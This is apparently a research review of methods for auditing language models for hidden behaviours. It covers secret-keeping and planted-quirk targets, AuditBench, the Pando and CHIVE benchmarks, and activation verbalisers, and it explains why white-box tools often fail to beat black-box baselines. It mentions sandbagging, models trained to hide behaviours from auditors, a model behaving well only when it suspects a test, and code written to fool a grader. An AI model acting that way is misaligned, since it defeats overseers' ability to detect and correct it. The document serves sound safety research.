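### Secrets and weaker auditors

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* shows the effect of the auditor's ability more clearly. It studied secret-keeping models and found that prefilling beat the white-box techniques. Its auditor was always a smaller model than the target and knew what kind of secret to look for.

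| What the target keeps secret | Auditor | Guesses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold", about which it gives hints | Gemma 3 4B | One |
| An encoded instruction in its prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Five |
| The user's gender | Gemma 3 4B | One, from two options |

An auditor without any evidence would guess the user's gender correctly half the time, so half is the natural prior-only baseline. For the secret word, according to the paper, the hints sometimes reveal the answer. A stronger auditor might solve more cases from the hints alone, which would leave less for any tool to add.

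The encoded instruction is the clearest case of a deliberately low baseline. It uses Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, which many language models can decode. The researchers chose an auditor that couldn't, because one that could would have read the instruction directly. This makes sense in a test of whether the tools can extract a secret, but the uplift applies only to auditors that can't decode Base64, and a real auditor could decode the text in seconds.

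Black-box methods do not always have the advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. The difference is plausible because a well-chosen prompt can make a model reveal a secret word, but a wrong answer looks the same whether the model is sandbagging or can't do better. A tool's uplift on one kind of hidden behaviour therefore does not reliably predict its uplift on another.

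### Why planted behaviours may flatter a tool

On AuditBench, document-trained targets were easier to audit with black-box methods too, and scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on them. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and rarely confessed, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

One likely reason is that the documents describe the behaviour in words, which a model can repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any training not to confess, document-trained targets admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for targets trained on conversations. A fault that emerged gradually during ordinary training might not be described in the training data, so success on document-trained targets could overstate how well any of these methods would work in a real audit.

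*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports a similar split with newer tools. Its white-box method begins by subtracting the weights of the original model from those of the target. Each resulting matrix of differences can be written as a sum of simple matrices:

W_target − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here u and v are directions, and the σ values are the sizes of the parts, largest first. The method keeps only the first part, assuming that the planted behaviour is concentrated there. It did substantially better than earlier methods on document-trained AuditBench targets, but stayed close to the baseline on conversation-trained targets.

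The study also tested a black-box alternative, which compares the scores that the target and a reference model give to each possible next word and exaggerates the differences. It performed as well as the white-box method. If the original model isn't available, the reference can be a model with a safety prompt. Because both methods compare models, this baseline helps separate the benefit of white-box access from the benefit of the comparison itself.

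The way researchers plant a behaviour may cause it to be concentrated in one part of the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who found that training on a single topic or habit changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. An agent that compared activations before and after such training identified the training's subject significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once and may not leave such a clear trace, so a tool that relies on the trace could do well in games and poorly in real audits.

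Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, turned this finding into a test for model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. The test has three steps:

1. Run the original and altered models on 10,000 ordinary web passages and average the difference in their activations over the first five tokens.
2. Decode this average difference into words.
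3. Ask a language model what share of the words relate to the planted behaviour.

The passages have nothing to do with the behaviour, so related words are a sign of an artificial trace. Wang and colleagues applied the test to models from a study by Szablewski and colleagues, who had planted the same harmless quirks using up to seven training methods. One quirk was about baking cakes, and models that had learned it from documents scored only about 75% to 78% for naturalness, where 100% means no related words.

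Narrow training can also damage a model. Two of the cake-baking models each showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself. A damaged model is harder to audit by questioning, so the no-tool baseline falls and white-box tools look better by comparison. But the damage can also make the tools less effective. Across 19 models from that study, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

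Wang and colleagues also made their own targets, medical models with a planted bias about a patient's race, gender or age. Their auditing agent could always question the target and read its reasoning, and each use of a white-box tool used up 2 of its 15 turns. That makes the comparison fairer, because an agent that uses a tool has fewer turns left for questions. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

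The effect of damage also varied in these medical models. A tool similar to the logit lens revealed more in models with the racial bias that had kept more medical knowledge, but less in models with the gender bias that had kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, and something else about the training may explain them, but they suggest that researchers can't correct for an unrealistic target by adding or subtracting a few points from the tool's uplift.

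Minder and colleagues recommended mixing ordinary conversations into the training data to hide the trace. Wang and colleagues tried this on the medical models, but it made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added conversations. It also had no benefit, since the medical models had almost no trace to begin with. Wang and colleagues had more success blending the altered weights back towards the original ones. For one model with the age bias, keeping 80% of the weight change left the bias about as strong as before and restored some of the lost medical knowledge, but at 60% or less the bias became too weak for the model to qualify as a target.

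## Prediction experiments that fix what the auditor can see

In most auditing games the auditor decides what to ask, so auditors with different tools also collect different evidence. Their budgets can differ too. Zhong and colleagues point out that AuditBench gave one black-box arm transcripts from a high-budget run of Petri, while the SAE arm got results for a fixed set of 50 prompts. Two 2026 experiments, Pando and CHIVE, remove these differences by giving every auditor the same transcript and varying only the tool. In both, the auditor predicts what the target model will do, and researchers can mark the prediction right or wrong.

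### Pando: ten examples of a hidden rule

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about cars to buy, films to watch and possible policy violations. Every input has ten fields, which for a car include its price, its miles per gallon and whether it is new or used. Each copy follows its own hidden rule, a decision tree that tests one field after another until it reaches an answer. The trees range in complexity from one field to four.

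A third of the models also learned to give their real reasons, as in "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70". Another third learned to give false reasons, taken from a decoy rule that shares no fields with the real one. The rest learned only to answer yes or no. This lets the researchers control how much an auditor can learn by asking.

The test of each model has four steps:

1. The model answers 100 new inputs, and the auditor sees ten of them, chosen at random, with the answers.
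2. The researchers run one tool on the same ten inputs and give the auditor its output.
3. GPT-5.1 reads all this and writes down what it thinks the rule is.
4. GPT-4.1 applies the written rule to the other 90 inputs, and the researchers count how many of the model's answers it predicts.

One control arm gets only the ten examples. Another also gets the model's explanations, which the researchers obtain by prefilling "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model write ten more tokens.

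Two of the white-box tools measure how strongly each part of the input affects the decision. The gradient method gives token *t* the score

s_t = ‖ ∂(L_yes − L_no) / ∂e_t ‖

where L_yes and L_no are the model's scores for the two answers and e_t is the embedding of the token. A field's importance is the sum over its tokens. Relevance patching does the same with modified rules for passing the signal back through the network. The other tools describe the model's internal state. They include the logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing, which draws a graph of the features that lead to the answer.

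The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for each type of training.

| What the auditor had besides the ten examples | No explanations | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
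| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The middle column shows the effect of the elicitation confounder. When the models explain themselves truthfully, relevance patching scores 6.4 points higher than the bare examples but 2.4 points lower than asking the model. A study without the asking control would have reported a clear success for the white-box tool.

Relevance patching helps when the model's reasons are missing or false, beating the better of the two black-box arms by 3.3 and 3.7 points respectively. These leads are modest, since each figure has a 90% interval of about 2 points either way. But all the arms faced the same models and inputs, so the comparison is more precise than the separate intervals suggest. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing ranged from 2.3 points below the bare examples to 0.5 above.

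Relevance patching helps more when examples are scarce. With three examples instead of ten, predictions made with it scored about 10 points higher than predictions made from the examples alone, for models that gave no reasons or false ones. The gap narrowed as the researchers supplied more examples. An auditor who can easily question a model at length would presumably gain less from the tool than one who has only a few logs.

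Prediction accuracy also misses part of what the tool contributes. Zhong and colleagues used F1 to score how well the fields mentioned in the auditor's written rule matched those in the real rule. On the four-field rules, relevance patching raised this score by 22.7 points but prediction accuracy by only 3.6. A four-field tree has 16 endpoints, so ten examples leave at least six unseen, and an auditor who knows the right fields still has to guess the outcomes at those endpoints.

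### What a model represents and what drives its decision

The gradient methods gave the auditor a single number per field and a note that high-scoring fields were more likely to be in the rule, while the circuit traces ran to as many as 200,000 tokens. Some of the gap could therefore come from the gradient output being easier to read rather than from its signal.

Zhong and colleagues tested the signal itself without an auditor. They converted the outputs of several tools into importance scores for the five binary fields in 80 of the car models, then measured how much of the variation in those scores each of two facts explained.

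| Tool | Which field it is | Whether the hidden rule uses the field |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Gradient | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| SAE features by raw activity | 10% | 2% |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gives a field much the same score whether or not the model's decision depends on it. One model outputs yes for used cars and no for new ones. On a used BMW, relevance patching gave the car's condition the highest score, 7.85, followed by price at 6.82. The SAE output for the same input included features for the BMW brand and car models. Those features are active because the text mentions a BMW, and they would be just as active in a model that decided by brand. Zhong and colleagues describe this as the difference between what a model represents and what it does.

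The SAE's failure in the last row may also be partly due to its labels, as in AxBench. The published descriptions of the features that ranked highest by gradient almost never mentioned anything to do with cars, so an auditor could not have connected them to a field.

Better engineering did not make the other tools useful. The researchers gave an AI agent, Claude Code, about 25 hours to improve on the best auditor, and it tried 78 variants. Its final version scored 82.7% on the car models against 80.7% for relevance patching, and 80.6% against 79.2% on the other two subjects. The agent tried SAE features, attention weights and several other signals and discarded them all. It also found that small tests are noisy, as the same code scored 83.5% in one quick trial on four models and 77.3% in another. That gap is larger than relevance patching's uplift, so a developer who tries a tool on a handful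 of models can easily see a benefit that isn't there. Zhong and colleagues report making this mistake several times, when a prompt that worked on their test examples turned out to have no significant effect.

Pando presents its negative results as more reliable than its positive ones. Every field in Pando corresponds to particular words in the input, which suits a method that scores words. A hidden objective may not correspond to any words.

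There is some reason to doubt the negative results too. Wang and colleagues took 80 of the car models that give no reasons and retrained them on the same rules by a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The released models had kept about 86% of the original model's score for chat quality and 47% of its score for natural reasoning, and retraining recovered much of the loss. When Wang and colleagues reran nine of the tools and baselines, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. This correlation doesn't show that the lens would beat the bare examples on a less degraded model.

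Damage to a model can also weaken the black-box arm. In a case that Wang and colleagues highlight, a released model wrote nothing when the researchers asked for its reason. Zhong and colleagues had tried mixing ordinary text into the training, which gave the non-gradient tools no reliable advantage. This was a weak test, because the mixed models that Wang and colleagues measured had even lower chat quality than the unmixed ones.

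### CHIVE: behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues' pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), uses no planted rules. It runs a target model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and flags behaviour that looks odd. It then edits the prompt in various ways, reruns the model 30 times on each version and records how often the behaviour appears.

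One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contains this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, for instance by giving it as 2 to 9. The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the error and tested that idea along with several others.

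| Edit to the prompt | Replies with the error | Change in points | Eligible as |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 | True claim |
| Rename them "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% | −77 | True claim |
| Rename only "max" | 17% | −70 | True claim |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | −43 | Neither |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 | Neither |
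| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | −13 | False claim |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 | False claim |

Karvonen and colleagues turn such results into claims for an auditor to judge. Each claim states that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear-cut, they include only true claims where the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false claims where it changed the frequency by 15 or less. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator thought each one worth testing.

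This tests counterfactual simulatability. By this standard, an explanation is good if it helps someone predict what the model would do on an altered input. The predictor here is an AI agent, while Hase and Bansal's study gave a similar test to people. "Gemma is misled by the parameter names" is a good explanation because the agent can use it to predict that new names will remove the error and that cutting the rest of the script won't.

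### No uplift from three tools

The auditor reads the transcript and a claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. An auditor with a tool can call it up to five times before answering. Depending on the tool, each call asks an activation oracle one question about a stretch of the transcript, or returns NLA descriptions or the 15 most active SAE features at each of up to 32 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues chose these three tools because each had been useful in earlier auditing games, some of which team members had helped run. The table gives the auditor's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. AUROC measures how reliably the auditor rates true claims above false ones, and 0.5 is chance.

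| What the auditor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three auditors. Karvonen and colleagues then varied the number of calls and tokens for Opus, and the uplift stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, with every 95% interval including zero. They got the same result on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and on all 4,433 claims about Gemma before filtering out the vague or confounded ones. Letting Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts and settings overnight made no difference either.

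*Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends testing such tools on questions that are hard for a black-box monitor. Karvonen and colleagues did something close to this with a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before it answers. They kept only the claims to which the transcript-only auditor gave a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The auditor's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.78, which left more room for improvement, but the tools still added nothing.

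### Descriptions without causes

A claim in CHIVE links a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools usually described both, but both were usually already visible in the transcript. The auditor needed the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the NLA descriptions for any explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour. It found one for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Searching every token of the transcript instead of only those the auditor had picked raised the figure to 1.2%.

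For randomNum, the NLA produced a relevant phrase, "likely generating a random integer between min and max". Karvonen and colleagues count this as a success because it helped the auditor suspect the names. But an auditor who reads the function and the wrong range side by side already has most of that clue without the NLA.

When the descriptions contained no stated cause, auditors often drew conclusions from what was missing. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The auditor had to judge the claim that stressing the need for natural-language replies would change the recommendation. The NLA descriptions contained nothing about which models can generate text, so the auditor correctly lowered the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.25.

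In another case, Gemma had to write a script for a tabloid headline in which a *Gilligan's Island* star "gave the crew more than expected", and it invented a story about secret charity. The NLA description of the word "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show. The auditor again took this as a sign that the word didn't matter, and lowered its probability that the word mattered from 0.34 to 0.20. This time it was wrong, because replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity story.

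The totals show the same habit. When access to the NLA changed the auditor's yes-or-no answer, it changed it to "no effect" more than four fifths of the time. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims, and overall accuracy fell by about 2 points. The same tool would have looked like a success in a study made up mostly of false claims, so a test of this kind needs a balanced set of true and false claims.

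### Why the same tools did better in auditing games

In an auditing game, the auditor can exploit the traces that narrow training leaves in the activations. To find a word-hiding model's secret word, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active just before the model replies but appear nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this strategy cannot work in CHIVE, where the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt. The words "max" and "min" should be active when a model reads a function with those names.

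The two kinds of test therefore reward different abilities. An auditor can find a planted secret by noticing that a concept is present at all. In CHIVE, many concepts are present for good reason, and the auditor has to work out which of them the behaviour depends on. Pando shows that planting alone is not enough to make activation readers useful. Its rules also come from narrow training, but they concern fields that appear in every input, so a list of active concepts contains all the candidates without showing which ones are right.

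SAEs are the only kind of tool that both teams tested, and they gave no reliable uplift in either experiment. Zhong and colleagues didn't test verbalisers, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't test gradient methods. Relevance patching would be a natural method to try on CHIVE, but the rules might not allow it. Karvonen and colleagues let their tools read the target model's internals but not change them or the prompt, because an auditor who can make changes could run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

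A gradient comes close to that line, since it estimates how the output would respond to a small change in the input. In Pando this reveals little about the test cases, because the auditor sees gradients for ten inputs and is tested on 90 others. In CHIVE, the gradient at the words "max" and "min" would roughly estimate the effect of renaming them. Pando's success with gradients is therefore compatible with CHIVE's failure with activation readers, and may depend partly on a kind of access that CHIVE was designed to exclude.

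### How far the null result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues accept the objection to CHIVE that nobody needs to predict the effect of an edit that takes a minute to run. They regard the benchmark as a stand-in for questions of the same form that nobody can check, and they argue that a tool deserves less trust on those questions if it fails on ones with known answers.

Sam Marks, a co-author, takes a more favourable view of the tools in a comment on the team's forum post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. Marks calls CHIVE a fair test and says its result counts against the tools, but doesn't think it tests the strongest case for interpretability, which concerns questions that are hard to settle from inputs and outputs. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested, and it is very difficult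 to build a realistic test that gives it the chance to do such harm. Or its answers might have flaws too subtle for people to notice.

This seems a reasonable limit on the result, but it also means the case for the tools is strongest where their uplift is hardest to measure. Marks had thought the tools might help on CHIVE. In one example, a reasoning model had to pick two television shows from a list of 14. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 replies when that show was listed first and in 4 of 30 when it was listed last, but its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. A tool could have flagged the position in the list as unusually prominent.

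A reader replied that such choices may come straight from patterns in the training data, such as lists that tend to start with the best item, which would leave little processing for a tool to detect. Karvonen and colleagues similarly point out that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices, and that a model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly. They add that auditors often want to know what a model believed, not what caused its behaviour. But a belief usually matters to an audit because of what it implies about the model's behaviour. Learning that a model thought an action was permitted is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought otherwise, which is again a counterfactual claim.

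Another limit is that nobody knows how well a perfect auditor could do, so a score of 0.81 might be close to the maximum. Karvonen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that it is possible to do better than the transcript-only auditor. They trained two target models on tens of thousands of claims about the models' own behaviour. The trained models beat Opus 4.8 by 0.015 and 0.033 on the unfiltered claims, but only matched it on the filtered ones. The gain doesn't appear to come from the models having access to their own internals, because Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. Records of past experiments on a model may therefore be a useful baseline.

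The same team also trained the models to explain their behaviour in words, then gave the explanations to other models that had to judge the claims. The explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones. The strong predictors could already do well from the transcript, and specific, confident errors in the explanations misled them.

### A better verbaliser and the same gap

The additional activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B did no better on CHIVE than the released one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, later had a similar difficulty when they tried to improve an NLA for the same model, using different tests. They gave it access to many layers and to earlier parts of the text, and briefly rewarded it for accurate claims. It improved on most of the tests, but not on the one that required identifying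 a cause.

In that test, Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. Sometimes Qwen picks that wrong answer because of the square, and sometimes it would have picked it anyway. The researchers check by removing the square and asking again. A language model then reads the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and tries to tell which case it is. Neither the improved design nor training beyond the first 100 steps made this easier.

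Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise, in which case the NLA may already report all of it. For some of their other tests, they consider a different explanation, that the information is in the activations but training doesn't reward the NLA for reporting it. Late in training, for example, the descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem less often, even though the activation could be rebuilt from them more accurately. If the same is true of causes, a description could get a high reward without mentioning what the model's answer depended on.

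Another of their results shows that a verbaliser's apparent value depends heavily on who reads the text. Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, so the NLA seemed to bring out knowledge that Qwen could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the essay, so an auditor of that ability could have learned most of what the NLA brought out by reading the essay.

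## How much can be guessed without looking inside

A strong reader has less need of an interpretability tool, as the native-language test showed. Bazzani and Mossing got similar results for inferring when a book was written and how old a blog's author was, though Claude Opus 4.8 did worse on age.

A prior-only baseline also withholds the target model's inputs and outputs. It tests whether an informed person would have guessed the cause that a tool reported.

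### Guessing the causes credited to NLAs

Much of the public evidence that interpretability tools generate useful hypotheses comes from four case studies in the NLA paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a language model could have guessed the cause of the behaviour in each case. They described each behaviour without its cause, then asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for their five best hypotheses, ten times each. A judge model, Opus 4.8, recorded the rank of the first hypothesis that matched the published cause. Both guessing models finished training before the NLA paper appeared, so they could not have memorised it.

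Three of the behaviours are familiar: the Russian replies to English prompts, the rigged calculation tool and the couplet that ended in "rabbit". In the fourth, called answer thrashing, a model kept stating a wrong answer even though it had worked out the right one in its reasoning. The table shows how many times the guesser named the cause in the ten attempts.

| Behaviour | Cause credited to the NLA | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
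|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | Training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreported tool result | The model had worked out the answer itself and trusted it over the tool | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning in poetry | The model picks a rhyme word before it writes the line | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Answer thrashing | The model had memorised a wrong answer to this problem | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

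For every behaviour and both models, the first three guesses included the cause at least 60% of the time. So researchers probably didn't need an NLA to think of these causes, including the faulty training data behind the Russian replies.

The exact rates are less reliable, because six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%, and there were only four behaviours. The poetry case is also a weak test, because Anthropic had already described this kind of planning in 2025 and the guessers may have read about it.

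A list of guesses is useful only if someone can check it. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could name roughly the right cause of almost any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. Checking is cheap when the suspected causes are in the prompt. A CHIVE investigation runs 10 to 15 experiments and costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model. Checking a hundred theories about training data would take far longer, so a tool that moved the right theory from 50th place to third would deserve credit even though the theory was already on the list. But that tool would be helping auditors choose between hypotheses, and in CHIVE the same kinds of tool didn't help them do so.

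Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can generate hypotheses in other work, such as scanning many transcripts for unusual descriptions or investigating a model with an unknown quirk. Guessing is less effective there because nobody has a symptom to describe. Any auditor can guess that a model sometimes thinks about how it will be graded, but can't tell from that guess which of 10,000 transcripts to read. General suspicions were also not enough for the agents that audited the chocolate-adding model without its training data, and these agents rarely won without an NLA.

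### Collecting guesses before the answer is known

A cause often looks obvious once someone has explained it. Karvonen and colleagues remark that none of the four causes is very surprising in retrospect, but they already knew the answers, so without the experiment their remark would be weak evidence that the causes could have been guessed. The guesses have to come from someone who doesn't know the answer yet. Older models make this possible after publication, but they fall further behind current models every month, and current models may have been trained on the paper.

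Hindsight can also affect the description the guesser receives. The researchers who wrote the four descriptions knew the causes, and a writer who knows that a model did the arithmetic itself may mention that the problem was easy and leave out details that suggest other causes. In the main CHIVE benchmark, the same team guarded against this by having a language model describe each prompt edit without knowing its effect. Similarly, in a hypothesis-guessing test, someone who has seen only the symptom could write the description.

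The judge also knows the answer, and may accept a guess as vague as "something is wrong with the training data". Researchers can measure this leniency by asking the judge to compare guesses about one behaviour with the cause of another, where any match is a false alarm. They should hold the tool's output to the same standard, because a description that mentions Russian is also much vaguer than a theory about mistranslated training examples.

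An audit team can support a later claim of discovery with a dated list of suspicions it wrote before opening the tool.

### Ten guesses instead of one

The number of guesses can change the prior-only score more than the guesser's skill does. Suppose a guesser's favourite suspicion is right for 12% of the models in an auditing game, and the next nine are right for 9%, 7%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 3%, 2% and 2%. Each model has one hidden behaviour, so the chances add up:

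12 + 9 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 53%

The guesser scores 12% with one guess, 28% with three and 53% with ten, without querying any model. If an auditor with a tool also makes ten guesses and identifies 60% of the behaviours, the auditor leads by 7 percentage points. The lead would appear to be 48 points if the guesser had only one guess. A prior-only baseline for AuditBench would need ten guesses too.

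A tool's output can also amount to many guesses. In CHIVE, an auditor could request up to 160 NLA descriptions before judging one claim. A reader who looks through that many descriptions for anything related to the answer, and ignores the rest, will often find something.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* asks an oracle for a model's secret word ten times and keeps the answer only if at least eight attempts agree. This filter kept 19% of cases, and 94% of the kept answers were right, compared with 47% of single unfiltered answers. The method depends on wrong answers varying between attempts, but a verbaliser with a strong prior could give the same wrong answer every time.

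### When the input text is enough

An activation verbaliser is a language model with general knowledge, so it can guess too. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* investigates this in three steps. In the paper, privileged information means facts about a model that can be learned from its internals but not by prompting it.

The researchers examined two methods. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbaliser to answer questions about the activations of a whole text. Patchscopes usually needs no training. It inserts one activation into the verbaliser's processing, once at each layer. The researchers counted the result as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer. The questions came from earlier evaluations of these methods and were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

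In the first step, the researchers gave the same language model the input text and the question but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six kinds of question.

| Language model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, neither method beat the model that was given only the text. The verbaliser and the target were versions of the same model, so they stored much the same facts. If a verbaliser answers "dollar" when the text mentions the United States, it may have extracted that fact from the target or supplied it itself, and these questions can't show which.

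But a verbaliser isn't given the text, so the second step tested whether the activations contain enough of it to answer the questions. The researchers trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave an ordinary Llama model the reconstructions and the same questions. When the reconstruction used the activations of every token, the six scores again averaged 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore have got its results by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, though this doesn't prove that it did.

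### Knowledge that the verbaliser supplies

In the third step, the researchers trained the target model on biographies of invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. The verbaliser never saw these biographies, so the two models had different knowledge. In one version, the attributes suited the names, such as Japan for a Japanese name. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used made-up names and made-up attributes.

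| Version | Text only, home country | LIT, home country |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the names | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Everything made up | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT seemed to work well when stereotypes gave the right answer, but failed when they didn't. Given activations from the target model trained on shuffled facts, it produced answers that matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the facts the target had learned.

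The researchers then did the reverse, training the verbaliser but not the target on a larger set of made-up people. A faithful description of the target's activations could not have contained facts about these people, yet LIT's scores averaged 0.27 over the six attributes. They were no higher when the target had also been trained on the facts, averaging 0.24. Both averages are low, and random guessing would score at least 0.10 because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

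These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and other verbalisers have done better. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles can recover biographical facts that a target model learned in fine-tuning and that don't appear in the input text. The oracles were never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Denamganaï's proof allows for a gain here because the transcript doesn't determine such facts.

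NLAs have also had some success with models that keep a secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers trained on ordinary models to twelve fine-tuned models that hinted at a secret word, and the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The word might be guessable from the hints alone, so the result needs a comparison with someone who reads only the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) verbalised the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those of the model it came from, which should remove much of the information available from the text alone. They still recovered the word for most of the models.

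### Testing whether a verbaliser reads or guesses

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to reconstructing nearby text, and notes that an oracle can sometimes answer without reading the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tests for the second problem by giving the oracle activations from the same words in different earlier contexts and checking whether its answers differ meaningfully. Because the words are identical, a consistent difference must come from the activations. An oracle that passes is reading the activations, but it may only be recovering the earlier context, which the auditor usually has.

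Another test compared the oracle with Qwen3-8B reading the full text. Both had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the last token's activation and 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 tokens. Only the second score beat Qwen3-8B's. A stronger reader of the text might have outscored the oracle in both cases.

In another control, the researchers trained a model on the same task as the oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed similarly. They ran this control only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. They conclude that if the result held on every task, oracles would be no more useful than text for monitoring a model, though oracles might still show which activations contain a piece of information.

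As a further control, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* suggests choosing questions that the verbaliser and the target answer differently. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, its own knowledge can't easily explain the change.

### Guesses at the start of an NLA's training

Before an NLA's main training, developers teach the verbaliser to imitate short passages in which Claude, having seen the text, guesses what the target model is thinking about. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a penalty in the main training then keeps the descriptions close to the style of those passages. The training reward can't guarantee that the descriptions are true, because a description can identify an activation as a shelf number identifies a library book, without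 describing what is in it.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that tested how much Claude's guesses matter. The experimenters trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and another using guesses they had told Claude to make false.

| Starting guesses | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before main training | Plausible claims after |
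|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text. The two NLAs rebuilt the activations almost equally well, although the second one's descriptions were almost entirely false. One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the end of the text correctly even when it invented everything else. An NLA trained on only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which covers the end of the text, still explained 67% of the variance.

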